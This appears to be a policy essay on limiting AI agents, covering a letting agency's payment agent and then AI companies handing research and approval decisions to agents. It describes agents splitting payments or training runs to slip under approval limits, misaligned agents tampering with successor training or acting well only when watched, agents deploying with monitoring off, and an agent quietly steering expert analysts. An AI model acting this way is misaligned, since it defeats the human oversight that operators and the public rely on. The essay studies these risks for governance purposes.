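The manager also requires the agent to get approval for any payment above £500. A roofer then charges £1,200 for a repair and sends three invoices of £400 each. The agent pays all three without prompting the manager for approval.

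This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The roofer may bill every job in stages. An agent might also split a bill by itself, because developers often want a blocked agent to look for another way to finish its task. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, for example, Claude usually tries to find a safer route. An agent that has learned only that £1,200 is too much could treat three payments of £400 as a safer route.

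A limit on total payments would catch the roofer's bill. If the agent needed approval whenever its payments to one contractor passed £500 in a month, it would stop at the second invoice, after paying £400 instead of £1,200. This limit is about as easy to enforce as the original one, because the payment system already has the figures.

A limit on total payments can also catch a large number of small mistakes that a limit on single payments would miss. An agent that made 60 wrong payments of £450 in a week would lose £27,000 without breaking the £500 rule. A weekly ceiling of £10,000 on all payments would stop it after 22 of them, at £9,900. Government of Canada guidance recommends a related control, a limit on how often an agent can act, which would also slow down an agent that had started sending the same wrong letter to every tenant.

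Terminal 3, another company in IMDA's case studies, limits how much its payroll agent can transfer. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets the maximum total, which is the base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against that limit and blocks any that would exceed it. The agent could still pay the wrong employee, but it can't empty the company's account.

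Ceilings work best when spending is predictable, as salaries are. The letting agency's spending is less predictable. If pipes burst in several flats during a cold week, the agent could reach the ceiling while tenants were still without water. Someone would have to be available to raise it, and if that happened often, the manager might set it too high to protect much.

A limit on total payments also has to add up the right ones. If the roofer billed through two companies, a limit for each contractor would miss the split, but a limit for each property would catch it. The roofer might also have an AI agent, which could discover that the agency pays invoices below £500 immediately and start sending only invoices below that amount. The agency doesn't control that agent and may not know it exists. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report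 for the Australian government, warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

### Checking the outcome

Limits on an agent's acts and on totals such as spending don't cover what the agent fails to do. Suppose a tenant writes that the kitchen smells of gas, and the letting agency's agent files the message under general enquiries. The agent has spent nothing and performed no reserved task, but the tenant could die. Ontario's harm clause covers harm from something left undone for much the same reason.

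A limit on outcomes would begin with a result the agency must avoid, such as failing to arrange an urgent repair within an hour. Software separate from the agent could search incoming messages for words like "gas" and alert the manager if no engineer was booked. Other limits could pause the agent if complaints doubled in a week or spending on one property rose far above its usual level. The manager wouldn't have to predict which action would cause the problem.

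The measurements need to come from somewhere other than the agent. If the agency counts a repair as finished when the agent marks it finished, the agent's mistakes will appear in the results as successes. Asking the tenant whether the heating works and comparing payments with the bank's records would be better. The Government of Canada similarly advises departments to keep the log of an agent's actions in a system that the agent can't change.

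The manager could also check some of the work that needs no approval. With the short list, the agent takes 950 actions a week without asking. If the manager reviewed a random 50 of them, at three minutes each, approvals and checks together would take five hours, a quarter of the time the long list requires. If 2% of those actions were wrong, a sample of 50 would include at least one mistake about 64% of the time, and four weeks of samples would about 98% of the time. The manager might still miss some mistakes, but would have time to examine each sampled action carefully.

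These checks mostly find problems after they have happened. That is acceptable if the agent has sent a tenant the wrong form, but less so if it has sent a notice to leave, because the tenant might move out before the complaint figures change. The manager should therefore still approve each notice before the agent can send it.

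## Decisions that AI companies keep for people

A letting agency's AI agent can harm the agency and its tenants, but agents inside AI companies help to build the next models, so a mistake there could affect everyone who later uses those models. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a November report from Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe how much of this work the companies have already given to agents. They call the process "handoff", and it will be complete when agents develop their own successors and no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of the work. They report that companies expect to reach that point in 2027 or 2028.

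The main danger is a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If such an agent worked on its successor, it could tamper with the successor's training or with the tests meant to detect misalignment. The next model might then have the same goals and more ability to pursue them. Nobody has shown this whole cycle happening. But standard tests recently failed to distinguish companies' ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, so a company could hand work to a misaligned agent without knowing.

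### How much agents already do

Pistillo and colleagues separate execution, review and decision-making, because companies have handed them over to very different degrees.

| Part of the work | What agents do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Write more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase; put in 5.7 workdays for each human workday in OpenAI's research organisation | Set goals and correct the agents |
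| Review | Check code and watch other agents for harmful behaviour | Examine a small selection of the activity that software flags |
| Decision-making | Design experiments in some projects | Set the overall direction and approve large training runs and releases |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how much of the research and development AI performs. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of this work at Anthropic, up from less than 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, "led" means that agents complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct them and approve the results. Anthropic also reported that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work it measured.

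An average of 26% could mean that agents lead a few tasks in every project, or every task in some projects and few in others. The second would be more worrying, because one of those projects could go wrong without anyone noticing. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to identify any line of research in which agents lead every task.

They also estimate that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity at OpenAI and Anthropic. Each week, monitoring software at Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts. People read about 50 transcripts a week, or at most one in a million.

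This estimate covers only dedicated safety reviews, and the Anthropic figures cover only its most-used internal platform. The estimate excludes engineers' reading of an agent's code before they use it, so people see much more than 0.01% of the agents' work. It is less clear how well they understand it, and Anthropic has acknowledged that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

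### Who chooses the experiments

Decision-making includes choosing what to research and authorising steps that could do serious damage. Agents have already started to choose what to research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project from April 2026 on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured progress towards closing the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

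In another test, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked different models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. The increase suggests that Claude's judgment is getting closer to that of Anthropic's researchers, but the test doesn't show that it is better, because Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly.

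The risk of misalignment is a reason for people to keep at least the most dangerous of these decisions. An agent can be excellent at research and still have the wrong goals, and its good results would make people trust it more. People's advantage in making these decisions is a less durable reason to keep them, because that advantage is shrinking.

### The go/no-go decisions

Authorisation means approving steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if the decision were wrong. Pistillo and colleagues' examples are starting an expensive training run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model inside the company or to the public, and weakening the oversight of agents. They report that people still make the consequential decisions, usually senior staff such as chief executives, chief scientists and members of safety committees. They base this on the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible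 Scaling Policy and OpenAI's September 2024 statement on safety practices.

A policy can assign a decision to a person today without committing the company to keep it that way. According to the report, it is unclear which decisions the companies would still reserve for people if agents became much more capable. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions", but did not specify which ones. Neither company appears to have published a list of decisions it will not delegate to AI. Each can also change its own policy, just as Anthropic gave most of Claude Code's approval prompts to a classifier.

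Decisions to weaken oversight probably belong at the top of any list of decisions reserved for people. An agent that turns off the monitoring of other agents makes every later breach harder to find, whereas someone who sets a fracture badly injures one patient, and a regulator can still find out. A catalogue of AI research tasks by the research group Epoch AI includes choosing experiments and committing large amounts of computing power, but it leaves out decisions to relax monitoring.

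The report also suggests reserving decisions to shut down agents or training runs for people, which seems less wise. In one incident at OpenAI, software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. It would be safer to let software pause a run immediately and require a person to approve restarting it. A misaligned agent might abuse this power to delay safety research, but people can usually undo an unnecessary pause.

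### A published list

Pistillo and colleagues propose three ways to measure whether people really control these decisions. One is for each company to disclose which decisions it reserves for people. They want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to develop a reporting standard, which could include common categories so that outsiders can compare companies.

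Outsiders could then at least notice when a company removed something from its list. But a list of AI development decisions is as easy to evade as the professional lists. If people had to approve any training run above a certain size, an agent could split the work into several smaller runs. A company could relabel an internal deployment as a test. The report separately proposes measuring how much computing power agents can use on experiments without approval. A limit on that total would catch much of the splitting.

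A list also doesn't show whether the person who approves a decision has formed an independent view of it. As evidence that people may not, the report cites a trial of how much an AI agent influenced expert analysts.

### The trial with 50 analysts

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 people with experience in causal inference to analyse data with Claude Code. The participants had to estimate whether an advisory programme helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend expanding or ending the programme.

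In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), every analyst made four choices that each had two defensible answers. One was whether to measure success by crop per hectare or by crop per dollar of operating costs. For each choice, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

The analysts agreed with the coin 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had had no influence. Even analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the trial. When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the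 final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The 86% figure applies to the four choices about method, not to the final recommendation, which is the closest equivalent to a go/no-go decision. The agent also favoured a randomly chosen recommendation, but this changed the analysts' answers by only about 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The agent seems to have influenced the recommendation mostly indirectly. In an exploratory analysis, its positions on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more popular one.

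Suppose agents at an AI company choose which safety tests to run on a new model, decide what counts as a failure and write the summary. A chief scientist could read the summary carefully, make the release decision personally, and still reach the conclusion that the agents' earlier choices had made likely. *Types of handoff to AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust. The chief scientist has kept the decision but given the agents a great deal of trust.

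The trial has clear limits. The researchers had told the agent to take sides, and they tested only one task. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third of them had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started.

In the trial, both answers to each question were reasonable, so an analyst who followed the agent made no mistake. The trial therefore doesn't show how often experts would approve a dangerous proposal. Working with the agent may have improved the analyses overall. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it. If the two groups were comparable, refusing the agent's help would have been a bad way to protect the analysts' independence.

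There are easier ways to protect a person's judgment. KIberblick reports the researchers' suggestions that an agent could make the best case for every option, or ask for the person's view before giving its own. An AI company could require both for the decisions it keeps for people. Neither would help much against a misaligned agent that deliberately weakened the case for one option.

### Testing the people who approve

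Apollo's next measure would be how many deliberately flawed proposals approvers reject when these are mixed in with real ones. This is similar to planting errors in an AI arbitrator's drafts. For example, a proposal to deploy a model inside the company might have a reassuring summary but record a failed safety test on page 60. An approver who signed off without really reviewing the proposal would miss the failed test.

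Other industries already test people who do this kind of work. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and medical laboratories must process test samples without being told the correct results. AI companies have begun to test their monitoring software, but the report found no published test of the people who review what the software flags.

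An approver who rejected every proposal would catch all the flawed ones, so companies should also report how many sound proposals their approvers reject. Someone outside the company has to set the test, since the company could choose obvious flaws. That holds even though Apollo, which already tests AI companies' monitoring software, might gain work from this recommendation.

A bigger difficulty is that the most important decisions are rare. Suppose a company makes 30 of them a year and a tester adds five flawed proposals. If the approvers reject four of the five, their true rate of catching flawed proposals could be anywhere from about 28% to more than 99%. Having the same people judge dozens of practice cases would give a more precise estimate, but they might try harder because they knew it was a test, or less hard because no real model was at stake.

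The test is still worth running. If approvers rejected none of the five, that would be strong evidence of a problem, and the company would learn from each missed flaw what its approvers hadn't read.

### A record of breaches

The third measure is a description of every case in which an agent, by accident or on purpose, made a decision that the company had reserved for people. OpenAI has published reports of this kind of behaviour, including a case in which its agents launched deployments with monitoring turned off. Such descriptions are useful because, unlike a score, they show how a limit failed.

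But a company can record only the breaches it finds. An empty record could mean that the limits work or that nobody is looking. A company that searches hard will appear worse than one that doesn't, so publishing a ranking by number of breaches would penalize companies for reporting honestly. Pistillo and colleagues would also allow companies to report confidentially to the government, which would reduce that problem, but the public would then have to trust officials to act on the reports.

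### Why a company might give up its list

Decisions reserved for people take up a larger share of development time as agents get faster. Suppose that developing a model takes 120 days, including 12 for these decisions. Removing them would save 10% of the time. If agents cut the other 108 days to 12, the whole process would take 24 days, and removing the human decisions would halve it.

Waiting for people already slows agents down. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Most of those waits are presumably for routine answers and instructions, so reserving a short list of major decisions for people would delay agents far less than this figure suggests. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code.

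Competition makes the delay riskier for a company. Anthropic expects that once models help to build their successors, an early advantage could grow into a lasting lead. A company that believes this may fear that two weeks of human deliberation will let a competitor take that lead. It might also think the world would be safer if it led, and so persuade itself that dropping the list of decisions reserved for people was the responsible choice.

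Despite this pressure, companies may still keep some decisions for people, because a badly misaligned model could ruin its developer and a careful review might prevent an expensive failed training run. But the company would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, while it would get most of the profit from being first. That is a good reason not to leave the list of reserved decisions entirely to the company.

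### Common limits, outside auditors and pacing laws

If every company had to stop at the same points, none would fall behind by letting people make the decisions at those points. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed "common limits" that companies could adopt individually. Companies would measure a model's progress partly by its pretraining loss, a measure of how well it predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI.

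In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea and published the company's loss figures. He wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds better AI with nobody in control. But pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn much of what makes them useful as agents, so a company could stay below the limit and still produce a much more capable agent. The promise would also be voluntary, so each company would have to trust its rivals to keep theirs.

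Outside auditors could provide some of that trust if companies let them see enough. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Much of what auditors see can still stay hidden from everybody else. The independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted, but readers could not check the reasoning.

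Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since details of how it speeds up research would be valuable to rivals. A list of decisions reserved for people is much less sensitive. Rivals would learn little from knowing that a named officer must approve any reduction in monitoring, so companies have a weaker excuse for keeping the list secret.

A law could reduce the pressure itself. In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. In the example above, people could make all their decisions during a 60-day wait, so the 12 days would no longer delay the company. Companies would then gain much less by giving those decisions to agents.

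The wait would need to bind competitors in other countries too. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has argued that one company pausing alone would only change who was in the lead. In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) quotes the letter's aim to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An agreement would have to include a way to check that nobody was secretly using a new model early, which would be difficult because the work happens inside companies' own data centres.

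Two bills introduced in Congress in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would instead give cabinet members emergency powers over AI. These powers might help after something has gone wrong, but they wouldn't require a company to keep any particular decision with its own staff. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws largely don't even make companies disclose how much decision-making they have handed to agents.

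### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has drafted rules for the models themselves, which THE Journal described in September 2026 in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of a task. A model must accept being shut down and fail a task rather than work around the rules.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent on Friday to finish a training run by Monday. On Saturday the agent finds that it needs more computing power than it may use without approval, and the approver isn't answering. The agent could meet the deadline by splitting the run into smaller ones, but under Microsoft's draft it should stop and miss the deadline.

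The draft addresses a weakness in Apollo's list, which covers what a company should reserve for people but doesn't affect what an agent does when it reaches that limit. However, the draft would not stop Microsoft's managers from authorising agents to approve training runs, and an agent that then approved one would be following the rules. A company would need both a list that binds its managers and models that follow it.

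The draft also depends on training, which nobody can yet rely on to give a model the intended goals. A misaligned model might follow its rules only when it thought someone was watching. Microsoft should therefore back the most important rules with permissions, for example by withholding computing power for a run until a person approves it. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.
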